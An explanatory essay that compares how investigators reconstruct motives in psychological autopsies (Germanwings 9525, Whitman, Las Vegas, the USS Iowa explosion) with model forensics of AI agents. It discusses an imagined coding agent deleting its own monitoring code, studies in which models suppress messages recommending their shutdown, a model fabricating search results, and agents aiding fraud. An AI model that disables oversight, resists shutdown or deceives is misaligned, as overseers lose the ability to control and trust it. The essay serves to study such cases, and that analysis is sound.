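# Explaining unexpected or destructive behaviour: how investigators reconstruct motives in people and in AI systems

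## What are we asking when we ask why someone did harm?

Detectives, courts and coroners have long tried to work out why people did serious harm. If the person has died, investigators can use a psychological autopsy, an inquiry into the person's state of mind based on interviews and records. AI companies and outside researchers now do similar work, called model forensics, to find out why an AI model acted badly. Both kinds of investigation are difficult partly because the word "why" covers several questions at once.

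*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay that argues for model forensics, opens with an imagined incident in which an AI company finds that its coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on its own, has deleted the code that monitors the agent's actions. The agent may have been getting rid of its overseer, or it may have been trying to speed up a slow program by removing one of the slow parts. Aditya and Gerson describe a nearly identical case in *Why did my model do that*, in which an agent puts a bug in its monitoring code. This looks like plain scheming, they write, but these models often do odd things out of confusion.

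### Language models and agents

A coding agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It writes by picking one, adding it to the end of the text and repeating the process. Developers create the model by running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers to improve its predictions over an enormous quantity of text, rather than by writing rules by hand. They then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Reinforcement learning does this regardless of what produced the behaviour, which is one reason a developer can be unsure what goals a finished model has.

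An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and responds to the results. Bau Lab (2026) ran six agents that had email, chat, a command line and their own file storage, and no human approved their individual actions. A transcript is the stored record of the instructions, reasoning, actions and results in one agent run. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text.

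### What can count as an answer

Suppose an engineer asks why the monitor disappeared. One correct answer is that the agent ran a delete command and its account had permission to delete. Another, at a lower level, is that the model's activations made this command the most likely next piece of text. Both answers give physical causes, but neither identifies the agent's motive, since a saboteur and an agent trying to fix a speed problem would both have run the command.

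A reason is something the actor saw as counting in favour of the act, such as "removing this module will make the program faster". The motive is what the actor wanted to achieve by the act, such as a faster program or one that is no longer monitored. People often confuse motive with intention, which means knowing what one is doing and meaning to do it, whatever the motive. Suppose an agent deletes a monitor. If it mistook the monitor for leftover test code, it did not intend to remove any oversight. If it recognised the monitor, knew that its developers wanted it kept and deleted it anyway to save two seconds, it did intend to remove oversight, even though its motive was only speed.

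*If we had a misalignment warning shot* mainly distinguishes between misalignment, where the model knew that its harmful act went against what the user wanted, and a mistake, where the model did not realise that it was doing harm. By this test, an act can be misalignment even if the motive was harmless. The essay opens by contrasting speed with subversion, which somewhat overlooks the agent that knowingly cuts corners.

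Other answers go beyond the single act to the agent's disposition or circumstances. A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances; AI evaluators also call it a "propensity". *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts tests of what a model can do with tests of whether it will misbehave. Relevant circumstances include the agent's instructions, the obstacles it faced, and whether anyone was watching.

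Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tried to measure how much different features of a situation affect whether a model misbehaves. They built 11 simulated settings, most of them workplaces, in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended switching it off. They varied 12 features of each setting independently and collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would serve some goal. Examples were a threat of replacement and a conflict between the AI's goals and those of the humans. The other six included the calendar date, irrelevant filler text, and instructions to act independently. The two groups predicted misbehaviour about equally well, so an investigator who looked only for a goal would have missed much of what predicted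 it.

In the team's first versions of these settings, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers reworked the scenarios until some misbehaviour appeared. They took precautions against fooling themselves, but the result still describes scenarios that people adjusted to produce the behaviour. It also depends on how the researchers sorted cases into strategic and non-strategic, which they describe as a judgement call.

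### Reasons as causes

Commands and permissions are clearly causes, but it is less obvious that reasons are. In the 1950s many philosophers thought they could not be, because they believed that giving someone's reason made sense of the act without saying what produced it. The philosopher Donald Davidson disagreed in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his analysis, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, which can be anything from a sense of duty to a passing whim, with a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, someone pulls weeds because he wants a beautiful lawn and believes that pulling weeds will help. Davidson called this pair the "primary reason" and held that it causes the act.

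His best-known example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that somebody is home. The man has done one thing, which can be described in four ways. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, because he had no reason to do it under that description. Similarly, "deleting a slow module" and "disabling oversight" can describe the same act by the coding agent, and much of the investigation consists of finding out under which description the agent had a reason for it.

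A person can have a reason for an act, perform the act, and still not have done it for that reason. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles. The poisoner wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way, and may himself be wrong about which reason made him do it. Davidson thought that only causation offered an account of what separates the reason he acted on from one he merely had.

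Opponents replied that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who receive a threat always give in. Davidson answered that anyone who sees a rock break a window knows the cause without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that isn't stated in terms of reasons.

His main argument depends on the lack of a better alternative, as he acknowledged. Even so, *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later survey of the debate, credits him with demolishing the old consensus, so thoroughly that many now think the causal view is obviously true. There are still dissenters. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a 2004 doctoral dissertation, argues that the standard argument fails and sketches a different account of action.

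The causal view appeals to investigators because it gives them something to check. If a reason is a cause, removing it should make the act rarer. Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors and gave it company files showing that the main client used the product to surveil a population. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethically troubling content from the files, the rate fell to 35%, by far the largest drop from any single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. So the model seems to have acted on more than one reason, and the reasons it cited were a poor guide to how much each one mattered.

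### Why this rather than that

People can cite different true causes to explain the same event. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, borrows the example of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Their answers don't conflict, because the peasant is asking why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why there is one in India rather than in other countries. Lipton proposes that a good answer cites a cause that made the difference, meaning one that is present in the case at hand and has no counterpart in the comparison case. For example, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but not if Jones had syphilis too.

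We can ask several such questions about the deleted monitor. Why did the agent delete it today, after leaving it alone in a hundred similar jobs? Something changed, maybe a new instruction about speed. Why did this agent delete it when another company's agent with the same job did not? Both had the instruction, so it can't explain the difference, and investigators would look at how the developers trained each model. Why did the agent delete the monitor and not some other slow file? This question comes closest to motive, and if the monitor was the slowest file, the speed explanation is much more plausible.

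Lipton notes that controlled experiments work the same way, by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. He admits that real cases are seldom this simple, and he leaves open how to explain those in which several differences reinforce or counteract each other.

### What the explanation is for

Which comparison matters depends on how the answer will be used. Blame, for example, depends largely on intention. Davidson's poisoner intends to poison Charles under either motive, though we may judge him less harshly if he acted out of mercy.

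To prevent similar harm, investigators need to find a cause that somebody can change, and that cause may have nothing to do with what the actor wanted. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete monitoring code, the agent could not have deleted it, either deliberately or by mistake.

Someone who wants to predict whether the harm will happen again has to ask about dispositions and about how often the circumstances will return. A motive alone is not enough because, as Davidson observes, a man may boast from vanity just once, and what later emerges as *the* reason was often one consideration among many at the time. Writers on model forensics partly avoid this problem by defining a model's motive as a simple factor that helps explain its behaviour across many situations, so a one-off hardly qualifies. Assuming the wrong disposition also gives the wrong forecast. Järviniemi and colleagues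 describe a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown. It may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may just tend to leave alone any process that humans have set up. These explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown procedure.

The right response also depends on why the agent did harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that if the coding agent was confused, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the agent meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive measures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when agents help users commit fraud, a model that fails to notice the harm needs different safeguards from one that notices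 and carries on.

### One act, many motives

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer cannot determine an agent's motives from its behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores how much the agent wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The observer knows the behaviour, π, and has to find a p and an R such that p(R) = π.

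Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the agent's behaviour. One has a planner that always takes the most rewarding action, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. Another has a planner that always takes the *least* rewarding action, with the same reward function but its sign reversed. In a third, the planner ignores rewards and the reward is zero everywhere. In the case of the deleted monitor, the agent wanted it gone under the first pair, wanted to keep it but always acts against its own wants under the second, and wanted nothing under the third.

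Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the motives behind it. Each explanation pairs goals with a way of pursuing them. They argue that the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, and that any sensible pair has a counterpart with the opposite goals that is about as simple. This part of their argument is less formal than the rest, since simplicity depends on the language used to measure it. People do read each other's motives, and often agree, so they must be relying on shared assumptions about how people think. An investigator of software needs such assumptions too.

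In practice, the competing explanations are more ordinary. Testers once gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, search results containing fake defamatory material about the company, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, closer investigation showed that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks.

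### Weighing the evidence

If no single act settles the matter, an investigator has to add up clues, and Bayes' rule says how. Let H be the hypothesis that the actor intended harm, M the hypothesis that it was a mistake, and E a piece of evidence. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, give the version that suits courtrooms, the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(M | E) = P(H) / P(M) × P(E | H) / P(E | M)

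The left side is the odds of H against M after the evidence. The first term on the right is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if M is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of intended harm in incidents like this one are 1 to 99, and that an agent that intends harm is three times as likely to delete the monitor as one that has made a mistake. The investigators then find that the agent hid the deletion, which they judge twenty times as likely if it intended harm.

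| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds of intended harm to mistake | Probability of intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Deletion | 3 | 3 to 99 | about 3% |
| Deletion and concealment | 20 | 60 to 99 | about 38% |

The deletion, which caused all the alarm, hardly moves the figure. The concealment moves it a lot, and mistake is still the better bet.

The factor of twenty is correct only if it compares how likely concealment is under each hypothesis *given that the agent has already deleted the monitor*. Suppose the "concealment" is a missing log file, and the agent had run a clean-up command that wiped both the monitor and the log. An agent that deleted the monitor by mistake would then usually have lost the log as well, so the true factor might be 2, making the odds 6 to 99, or less than 6%. Fenton and Neil (2021) give a courtroom example in *Calculating the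 Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*. A DNA match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and an eyewitness a ratio of 5, which gives 500 if the two are independent. If the witness heard about the match before speaking, the second ratio drops to 3 and the total to 300.

A more common error is to forget the starting odds. In the trial of Sally Clark, whose two babies had died, an expert testified that the chance of two such deaths from natural causes was one in 73 million. Critics have disputed the figure, but Mortera and Dawid focus on how easily people mistake it for the chance that she was innocent. People could make the same error with the claim that "an agent that made a mistake would hardly ever hide it", by concluding that an agent that hid what it did probably didn't do it by mistake.

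It is unclear where the starting odds for an AI agent should come from. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations, which is a fair reason to begin sceptical. But the cases were chosen to make that point, so we can't use them to estimate how often such behaviour has a benign explanation.

The 38% figure also holds only if intended harm and mistake are the only possible explanations. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures will come from pursuing wrong goals or from nonsensical actions that serve no goal. If an investigator adds such incoherence as a third hypothesis, the odds of intended harm to mistake stay at 60 to 99, but the probability of intended harm drops below 38%.

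## How do investigators reconstruct the motive of someone who cannot be questioned?

In 1958 Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner-coroner of Los Angeles County, could not classify a number of drug deaths. Toxicologists could tell him which drug had killed someone, but not whether the person had meant to die. He asked for help from Edwin Shneidman and Norman Farberow, the psychologists who ran the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center. This work led to the psychological autopsy. Shneidman explains in *The Psychological Autopsy* that he coined the name. The method focuses particularly on how the person lived just before death.

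Coroners distinguish the cause of a death from its mode, which is natural, accident, suicide or homicide. If a woman drowned in her swimming pool, the cause is drowning, but the mode could be accident, suicide or homicide. Shneidman estimated that the mode is unclear in 5 to 20% of the deaths that officials certify, usually because they can't choose between suicide and accident. For an overdose, he asked, "Would she be surprised to know that she was dead?", because the choice depends on whether she intended to die.

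Shneidman separated the question of why someone died by suicide from the question of whether they had. Everyone agreed that Ernest Hemingway had killed himself, for example, and people still wanted to know his reasons. Shneidman thought a psychological autopsy could help here too, but he was more cautious about it. He warned that people who feel they understand such a death can't know whether the reasons they have in mind were the dead person's own.

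### Interviews, records and cross-checks

Shneidman interviewed spouses, lovers, parents, grown children, friends, colleagues, supervisors and doctors. He telephoned first, then went to the home and asked something like "what was he like?" He approached sensitive subjects indirectly. If he wanted to know whether a man had lost his appetite, he asked about favourite foods, and the widow would often mention that nothing she cooked had pleased him lately. A direct question would have made her guarded and shown her what he was looking for.

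Colleagues kept asking him for an outline, so he wrote one with 16 headings and told them not to follow it rigidly. It covers the person's history and personality, usual reactions to stress, recent upsets, drinking and drug use, relationships, and changes in habits before death. Another heading, the "life side", covers successes and plans, so the investigator also has to look for evidence against suicide.

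Documents matter as much as interviews. Scott, Swartz and Warburton (2006), in *The Psychological Autopsy*, list medical, psychiatric, school and employment records, private journals, computer hard drives, wills, and the police, autopsy and toxicology reports. Investigators need these records partly because the people they interview are not neutral. A finding of suicide can bring shame on a family and cost them an insurance payment. One widow showed Shneidman a suicide note she had hidden from the police. Canter (2000), in *Psychological autopsies*, explains that investigators collect many kinds of sources so that bias in any one does not distort the whole picture. This works less well if the relatives have spent a month discussing the death with each other.

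*Evolution of the Psychological Autopsy Over 50 Years* (Botello, Noguchi and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Los Angeles coroner's office does this cross-checking in a meeting called the Mode Conference. An investigator reports on the scene of death, a pathologist on the body, a toxicologist on the drug tests, and a mental health expert on the interviews and records. They discuss the case, and the chief medical examiner considers their consensus when deciding the mode of death.

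In a 1987 guide, which Canter reprints, the psychologist Bruce Ebert tells investigators to draw a chart with columns for murder, suicide, accident and natural death, and to enter each piece of evidence under the mode it supports. Scott and colleagues use Ebert's example of an experienced skydiver whose parachute did not open. He had high blood pressure and high cholesterol, faced fraud charges, and had told people his life was over. He also had an angry business partner who stood to lose a lot of money. He may have had a heart attack in mid-air, chosen not to open the parachute, or jumped with one that was faulty or that his partner had swapped. Interviews can provide evidence of suicide and identify an enemy who might have killed him. For natural death and accident, the investigator would learn more by examining his heart and the parachute.

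Shneidman thought the four modes were too crude, because people often contribute to their own deaths without clearly choosing to die. He wanted death certificates to rate the person's intention to die as high, medium, low or absent. The coroner's office in Marin County, California, tried this on 978 deaths in 1971 and 1972. It gave a medium or low rating to 26% of the natural, accidental and homicidal deaths combined, and to about two thirds of the accidents alone. The coroners were willing to make such judgements, but these figures don't establish that the judgements were correct. Carelessness or heavy drinking alone could be enough for a medium rating.

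### When the question is why

Jacobs and Klein-Benheim, in *The Psychological Autopsy*, describe a death that nobody doubted was a suicide. A bank's chief executive, aged 55, killed himself in October 1988 after a meeting at which others criticised the bank's management. In Massachusetts, his estate could receive workers' compensation only if an injury at work had left him of unsound mind and caused his suicide.

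His wife had noticed no change in how he ate or slept. His secretary remembered him looking gloomy after the meeting but better a few days later, and his medical records showed a man who looked after his health. All this was evidence against depression. He wrote in a note that he feared for his family's wealth, and presented his death as a solution. The psychological autopsy found no mental disorder. It attributed the suicide to a weakness in his personality: his self-esteem depended on providing for his family, and he could not bear the shame of failing. The judge dismissed the claim.

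The finding about his mental health rests on several sources that agree. The finding about his personality is much weaker, since many men stake their self-esteem on their work and survive a crisis at the office. It also depends on treating the trouble at the bank as background, when that trouble could equally explain why that October differed from the years before. The law required someone to separate the effects of his job from those of his own psychology, and it isn't clear that the evidence allows this.

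### The Operational Criteria

Coroners in different places used to apply different standards for ruling a death a suicide, and many had no written standard. In 1984 the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, began bringing together coroners, medical examiners, statisticians and suicide researchers to write one. They defined suicide as death from an act that a person inflicts on himself with intent to kill himself, so whoever certifies the death has to establish that the act was self-inflicted and that the person intended to die. According to the CDC's *Operational Criteria for Determining Suicide*, most certifiers find intent harder to establish.

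The full Operational Criteria for the Determination of Suicide have 22 items, which fall into four groups:

| What the items bear on | Items |
|---|---|
| Self-infliction | A finding that the death was self-inflicted; evidence for this from the autopsy, toxicology, witnesses, the police investigation, the person's psychology and the person's own statements |
| Intent: state of mind and circumstances | A finding that the person intended to die; suicidal thoughts; serious depression or mental disorder; stressful events or losses; awareness that the means was likely to kill |
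| Intent: what the person expressed | An explicit statement of intent; an explicit non-verbal sign, such as a note or drawing; a farewell, a wish to die or an acknowledgement of approaching death; hopelessness; an earlier threat |
| Intent: what the person did | Unexpected preparations for death; efforts to obtain or learn about the means; precautions against rescue; rehearsal; an earlier attempt |

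Two of the items, self-infliction and intent, are the conclusions that the other twenty are meant to support. The criteria have no cutoff score for ruling a death a suicide. Their main use is to prompt certifiers to look for evidence. CDC pointed out that a certifier who never collected evidence about intent might conclude that there was no intent. Some certifiers insisted on a note before ruling a death a suicide, although CDC estimated that only about a third of people who kill themselves leave one, and Jacobs and Klein-Benheim put the figure below 15%.

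The criteria for ruling a death a suicide hardly address motive. A recent loss might be someone's reason for wanting to die, but under the criteria it counts only as evidence that the person wanted to.

Some of the items may also be weaker evidence than they look. In *Empirical Criteria for the Determination of Suicide Manner of Death*, Jobes, Casey and colleagues (1991) asked 70 medical examiners to fill in a longer checklist, which included all 22 items, for recent deaths they had certified as suicide or accident. In the half of the sample set aside for testing, earlier threats and every item in the last group of the table were as common among the accidents as among the suicides. However, the researchers treated the examiners' own verdicts as correct, and they had asked for cases that needed fairly deep investigation. An accident may well have needed such investigation because there were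 signs of suicide, so these items could still be good evidence in ordinary cases.

### The FBI's version

The FBI tries to answer the same questions with a method called equivocal death analysis. According to Canter, a critic of the method, the agents work from the crime scene material and whatever else the police have collected, and do not interview the people who knew the dead person. They therefore can't ask follow-up questions, and they depend on what earlier interviewers thought worth asking. The best-known example is the analysis of a sailor whom the agents blamed for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa.

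The agents also saw their conclusions differently, as professional opinions based on long experience of violent death, and said that police work required opinions that did not equivocate. By their own count, they had reached a conclusive opinion in 42 of 45 cases. A coroner can write "undetermined", and Shneidman thought that more of them should. Canter wants investigators to list every feasible explanation, and what evidence would support or rule out each one, before they weigh the evidence they have.

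### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings airliner flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The French air accident authority, BEA, investigated to improve safety rather than to assign blame. Its reconstruction began with the aircraft's two flight recorders, one for sound and one for data.

According to BEA's *Final Report* (2016), the captain left the cockpit at about 9:30, leaving the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, alone. Less than half a minute after the door closed, the altitude selected on the autopilot changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value the system accepts, and the aircraft began to descend. Over the next few minutes, the selected speed changed repeatedly, ending at the maximum. Controllers kept calling but got no answer. The recorder picked up the buzzer used to request entry to the cockpit, calls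 from the cabin, knocking, and finally violent blows on the door, which stayed locked.

An innocent explanation would require a technical fault, a mistake or a pilot who had collapsed. The recorded data showed no fault that could have contributed. Setting the wrong altitude by mistake would not explain the silence or the locked door. Collapse doesn't fit the speed changes, which continued for more than four minutes after the descent began, and investigators could hear the co-pilot breathing until seven seconds before the impact. BEA concluded that the co-pilot had acted intentionally. In the last two minutes, somebody moved the co-pilot's control stick slightly, not enough to disconnect the autopilot, and the recordings don't show why.

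All this would fit a decision he made on the spot, once he found himself alone. The evidence for planning came from the flight to Barcelona that morning, with the same crew. The captain left the cockpit on that flight too. While he was away, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, and later it was at 100 feet for most of a nearly two-minute period. It settled at 25,000 feet two seconds before the buzzer sounded at the door. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) explains that the aircraft was already in a normal descent and the settings did not affect its path. Nobody noticed them, because French controllers' screens did not yet show selected altitudes either. Turning the dial too far by accident could explain the three seconds, but nearly two minutes is much harder to explain that way. The Associated Press (2015) reported that the settings, which BEA published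 in May, seemed to support premeditation, while the authorities were "still puzzling over why" he had done it.

German prosecutors also said that officers had found torn-up sick notes at his home, including one for the day of the crash, and that a tablet computer showed recent searches about suicide and cockpit door security.

The BEA's account of his state of mind came largely from medical records. He had interrupted his pilot training in 2008 during a severe depression that lasted until July 2009, and from then on his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. In December 2014 he began to show symptoms again. He saw several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. None of them told the aviation authorities, and he did not give the airline all his sick notes. Pilots and instructors who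 had flown with him in the previous months had noticed nothing worrying.

Lubitz's relatives and private doctors used their right not to speak to the air accident investigators at BEA, so the investigation lacked Shneidman's main source, the people closest to the dead man. The psychiatrists BEA consulted could not reach a firm diagnosis, but most of them thought the records were consistent with a psychotic depression.

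BEA established what he did and that he meant to do it, and the settings on the earlier flight make some planning very likely. It thought he probably hid his illness because he feared losing his licence and had no insurance to cover the lost income. He also still owed money for his training, for which he had borrowed about €41,000. These facts help explain why he was still flying, but not why he killed 149 other people, since most people with severe depression, debts and a threatened career harm nobody else. An illness can help cause an act without being the person's reason for it, and no investigator has found a statement of his reason.

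### Charles Whitman

Whitman, a 25-year-old student and former Marine, did leave a statement. On 1 August 1966 he killed his mother and his wife, then shot people from the tower of the University of Texas at Austin, killing more than a dozen before police shot him dead. In a letter begun the evening before, he described unusual and irrational thoughts that he could not shake off, and asked for an autopsy to check for any visible physical disorder. He wrote that he loved his wife and could not pinpoint a specific reason for killing her, but he then suggested a couple, including sparing her the embarrassment of what he was about to do.

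The letter and the weapons and supplies he carried up the tower left no doubt that he knew what he was doing and meant to do it. A university psychiatrist who saw him that March noted that he talked of going up the tower with a deer rifle and shooting people.

The pathologist who carried out the autopsy found a small brain tumour and thought it had nothing to do with the killings. John Connally, the governor of Texas, then appointed a commission of medical experts, who re-examined the tissue and identified a glioblastoma, a highly malignant type of tumour. In September 1966 they reported that the tumour could conceivably have contributed to the killer's inability to control his emotions and actions, but that they could not clearly establish how it was related to what he did that day. They said that existing knowledge of the brain did not explain his actions. They also declined to make a formal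 diagnosis of mental illness, because they had no recent psychiatric examination to rely on.

The commission had good reason not to conclude that the tumour made Whitman kill, though many people remember the case that way. Most people with such tumours never attack anyone, so the tumour alone can't explain why he did. To show that it made a difference, the experts would have needed to know how he would have behaved without it, which they couldn't learn from a single man who was already dead. His violent father, his parents' recent separation and his amphetamine use were other possible causes. Any of these might have acted together with the tumour, or the tumour might have had no effect.

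Investigators usually want the actor's own account more than any other evidence, and here they had one in his letter, which he wrote within hours of the killings and with no obvious reason to lie. The letter established that he acted intentionally, but it did not explain his motive, because he was trying to understand that himself.

### Las Vegas

Stephen Paddock left no note and almost no other evidence of his motive. On 1 October 2017 he fired from his hotel room into the crowd at an outdoor music festival in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people that night, and two more later died of their injuries. He shot himself before police entered the room. He had spent months buying weapons and days moving them into the hotel, so nobody seriously proposed that he had acted by mistake or on impulse. The Las Vegas police closed their investigation in August 2018 without finding a motive.

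The FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit meanwhile set up the Las Vegas Review Panel, a group of specialists who spent about a year studying why the gunman had attacked. The panel published its main findings in January 2019. It found "no single or clear motivating factor" and no evidence that he had acted for a political or religious cause, that anyone had helped him, or that he had wanted revenge on the hotel or the people he shot.

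The panel did describe several things that it thought had contributed. Paddock was 64, his physical and mental health were getting worse, and he wanted to control when and how he died. The panel also thought that he wanted some degree of infamy, and that he may have been following the example of his father, a bank robber who had once been on the FBI's most wanted list. In FBI interview records made public in 2023, a fellow gambler suggested that Paddock had been angry at how casinos treated their big customers, but this was one acquaintance's guess.

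The panel's explanation of his suicide is fairly convincing, since failing health and a wish for control are common reasons for wanting to die. Its explanation of the murders depends much more on a desire for infamy, and there is little evidence for that. He went to great lengths to keep his thoughts private, while someone who wants to be remembered for a massacre might be expected to leave a message about it.

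"No single or clear motivating factor" also combines a claim about Paddock, that he had several reasons and none was sufficient alone, with a claim about the evidence, that it did not reveal a clear motive. The second claim would be just as true if he had had one simple reason and told nobody. A year of work did not show whether he had several reasons or only one.

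## How reliable are reconstructed motives?

The Las Vegas panel at least knew that Paddock had fired the shots. Investigators in the case of the battleship USS Iowa worked out a detailed motive for an act that may never have happened.

### The explosion on the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989, during a firing exercise in the Atlantic, gunpowder exploded in the middle gun of the USS Iowa's second turret while sailors were loading it. The rear of the gun was still open, so the blast spread through the turret. It killed 47 men, including everyone who had seen what happened in the gun room. According to *The USS Iowa Tragedy*, by the Naval History and Heritage Command, sailors then removed the bodies without accurately recording where they lay, and threw much of the damaged equipment overboard.

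There were good reasons to suspect an accident. The gun crew was using a powder whose labels warned against firing it with shells that heavy. Only 13 of the 51 turret positions that required a qualified sailor had one. The man operating the rammer, which pushes the shell and then the bags of powder into the gun, had never done so in a live firing. Someone in the turret had reported a problem with the middle gun moments before the explosion. Rear Admiral Richard Milligan, who led the Navy's investigation, testified that he had expected to find an accident.

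In early May, Milligan learned that Clayton Hartwig, the 24-year-old in charge of the middle gun, had a life insurance policy that named a shipmate as beneficiary and paid double for an accidental death. Hartwig had bought it more than two years earlier, but Milligan left that out of his report. The Navy's criminal investigators began to look into Hartwig's life.

The Los Angeles Times article *Iowa Sailor Seen as Lonely, Troubled* described what investigators collected about Hartwig. Witnesses said that he had attempted suicide at school, knew how to make explosives and had talked about wanting to die in the line of duty. He kept a scrapbook on ship disasters and owned a book about revenge. Friends called him shy and lonely, and he had boasted in letters about a secret posting to London that the Navy never gave him. His sister denied that he was depressed or suicidal. Leaks to the press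 suggested that he had acted over a failed romance with a shipmate, but the investigators found no evidence of one.

After hours of hostile questioning, one sailor directly implicated Hartwig in the explosion. He took the statement back when the investigators asked him to confirm it. Navy officials kept citing it, including to Congress, without mentioning the retraction.

The Navy then asked the FBI for an equivocal death analysis. Navy staff told the two FBI agents that the explosion was sabotage, and gave them the sailor's statement without saying he had withdrawn it. The agents concluded that Hartwig had killed himself and staged his death to look like an accident. This theory was very hard to disprove, because anyone who believed it could dismiss signs of an accident as staged.

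Meanwhile, a technical team ran more than 20,000 tests and analyses, trying to ignite the powder with flames, static electricity, impact and other possible accidental causes. None of these seemed to explain the explosion, so Milligan concluded that somebody had caused it deliberately. Proceedings, a naval magazine that defended his report in 1990, quotes him calling this logic "inexorable and relentless". But this reasoning works only if the list of possible accidents is complete and the tests are realistic. One possible accident was an overram, in which the rammer pushes the powder too far into the gun. The team tested for this with bags filled mostly with wooden pellets.

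The Navy also needed a device that Hartwig could have used. It first proposed an electronic timer, but the FBI's laboratory found no sign of one, and Navy technicians later agreed. The Navy then proposed a chemical igniter instead and continued to accuse Hartwig. If investigators can change the supposed weapon and stay just as sure of the culprit, their confidence was probably never based on the physical evidence.

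Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the Navy, cited the circumstantial evidence about Hartwig as a reason to think the explosion was deliberate. But the FBI agents had assumed it was deliberate when they interpreted much of that evidence, and neither the Navy nor the FBI had independently established that anyone had caused it on purpose. Hartwig could have improvised, but a planned attack was less likely because he was not due to work in the turret that day. His superiors put him back on the list only the night before, because the gun crew was so inexperienced.

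On 7 September 1989 the Navy announced that Hartwig had most probably caused the explosion.

### The accusation falls apart

Hartwig's family protested and Congress held hearings. In March 1990, a House of Representatives panel called the case against him "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast*.

GAO, the audit office of Congress, asked scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, to check the Navy's technical work. Sandia could not check the encrusted metal fibres that the Navy considered important evidence of an igniter, because the Navy could no longer find them, as GAO's Frank Conahan told the Senate in *Battleships* (1990). Investigators had also found ordinary steel wool fibres on the middle gun's shell. Sandia's final report, which GAO published as *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion*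 (1991), described fibres indistinguishable from these on the shells from the turret's other two guns, which had not exploded. Sandia also found such fibres in grooves on the middle gun's shell that the blast could not have reached. The chemical traces had ordinary sources too, such as a solvent that sailors had used to free the stuck shell.

Sandia confirmed that the rammer had pushed the powder right up against the shell. Its scientists suspected that doing this at high speed could crack pellets of powder and ignite the neighbouring bag. Tests imitated such an impact by dropping real bags of powder, and on 24 May 1990 the 18th drop caused an explosion. The Navy reopened its investigation.

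Sandia then estimated how likely a high-speed overram was to ignite the powder bags. Five bags chosen at random from the ship's supply had a 1 in 6 chance of including an especially sensitive arrangement, and a high-speed overram would ignite such a set about 1 time in 11. The combined chance is about 1 in 70, or as much as 1 in 16 allowing for statistical uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times, in *Cause of Blast on Battleship Iowa Eludes New Probe*, reported the 1 in 16 figure as the probability that the explosion was an accident.

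People made the same mistake with the figure of one in 73 million in the Sally Clark trial. Sandia had estimated the chance of an explosion given a high-speed overram, not the chance of an accident given an explosion. Estimating the chance of an accident also requires knowing how often crews rammed powder at high speed, and comparing how likely an accident was with how likely sabotage was. *Proceedings* pointed out that impact had never before ignited the powder in one of the Navy's big guns. That counts against an accident, but it is also extremely rare for gunners to blow up their own turrets.

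In October 1991 Admiral Frank Kelso, the new head of the Navy, announced that "the exact cause cannot be determined". The Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Apologizes for Tying Sailor to Blast* (1991) that he also expressed his "sincere regrets" to Hartwig's family. He still maintained that nobody had established a plausible accidental cause. GAO said that Sandia could neither confirm nor disprove that the explosion was deliberate, so Canter's later claim that the technical evidence supported an accident goes too far.

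### Do experts agree, and are they right?

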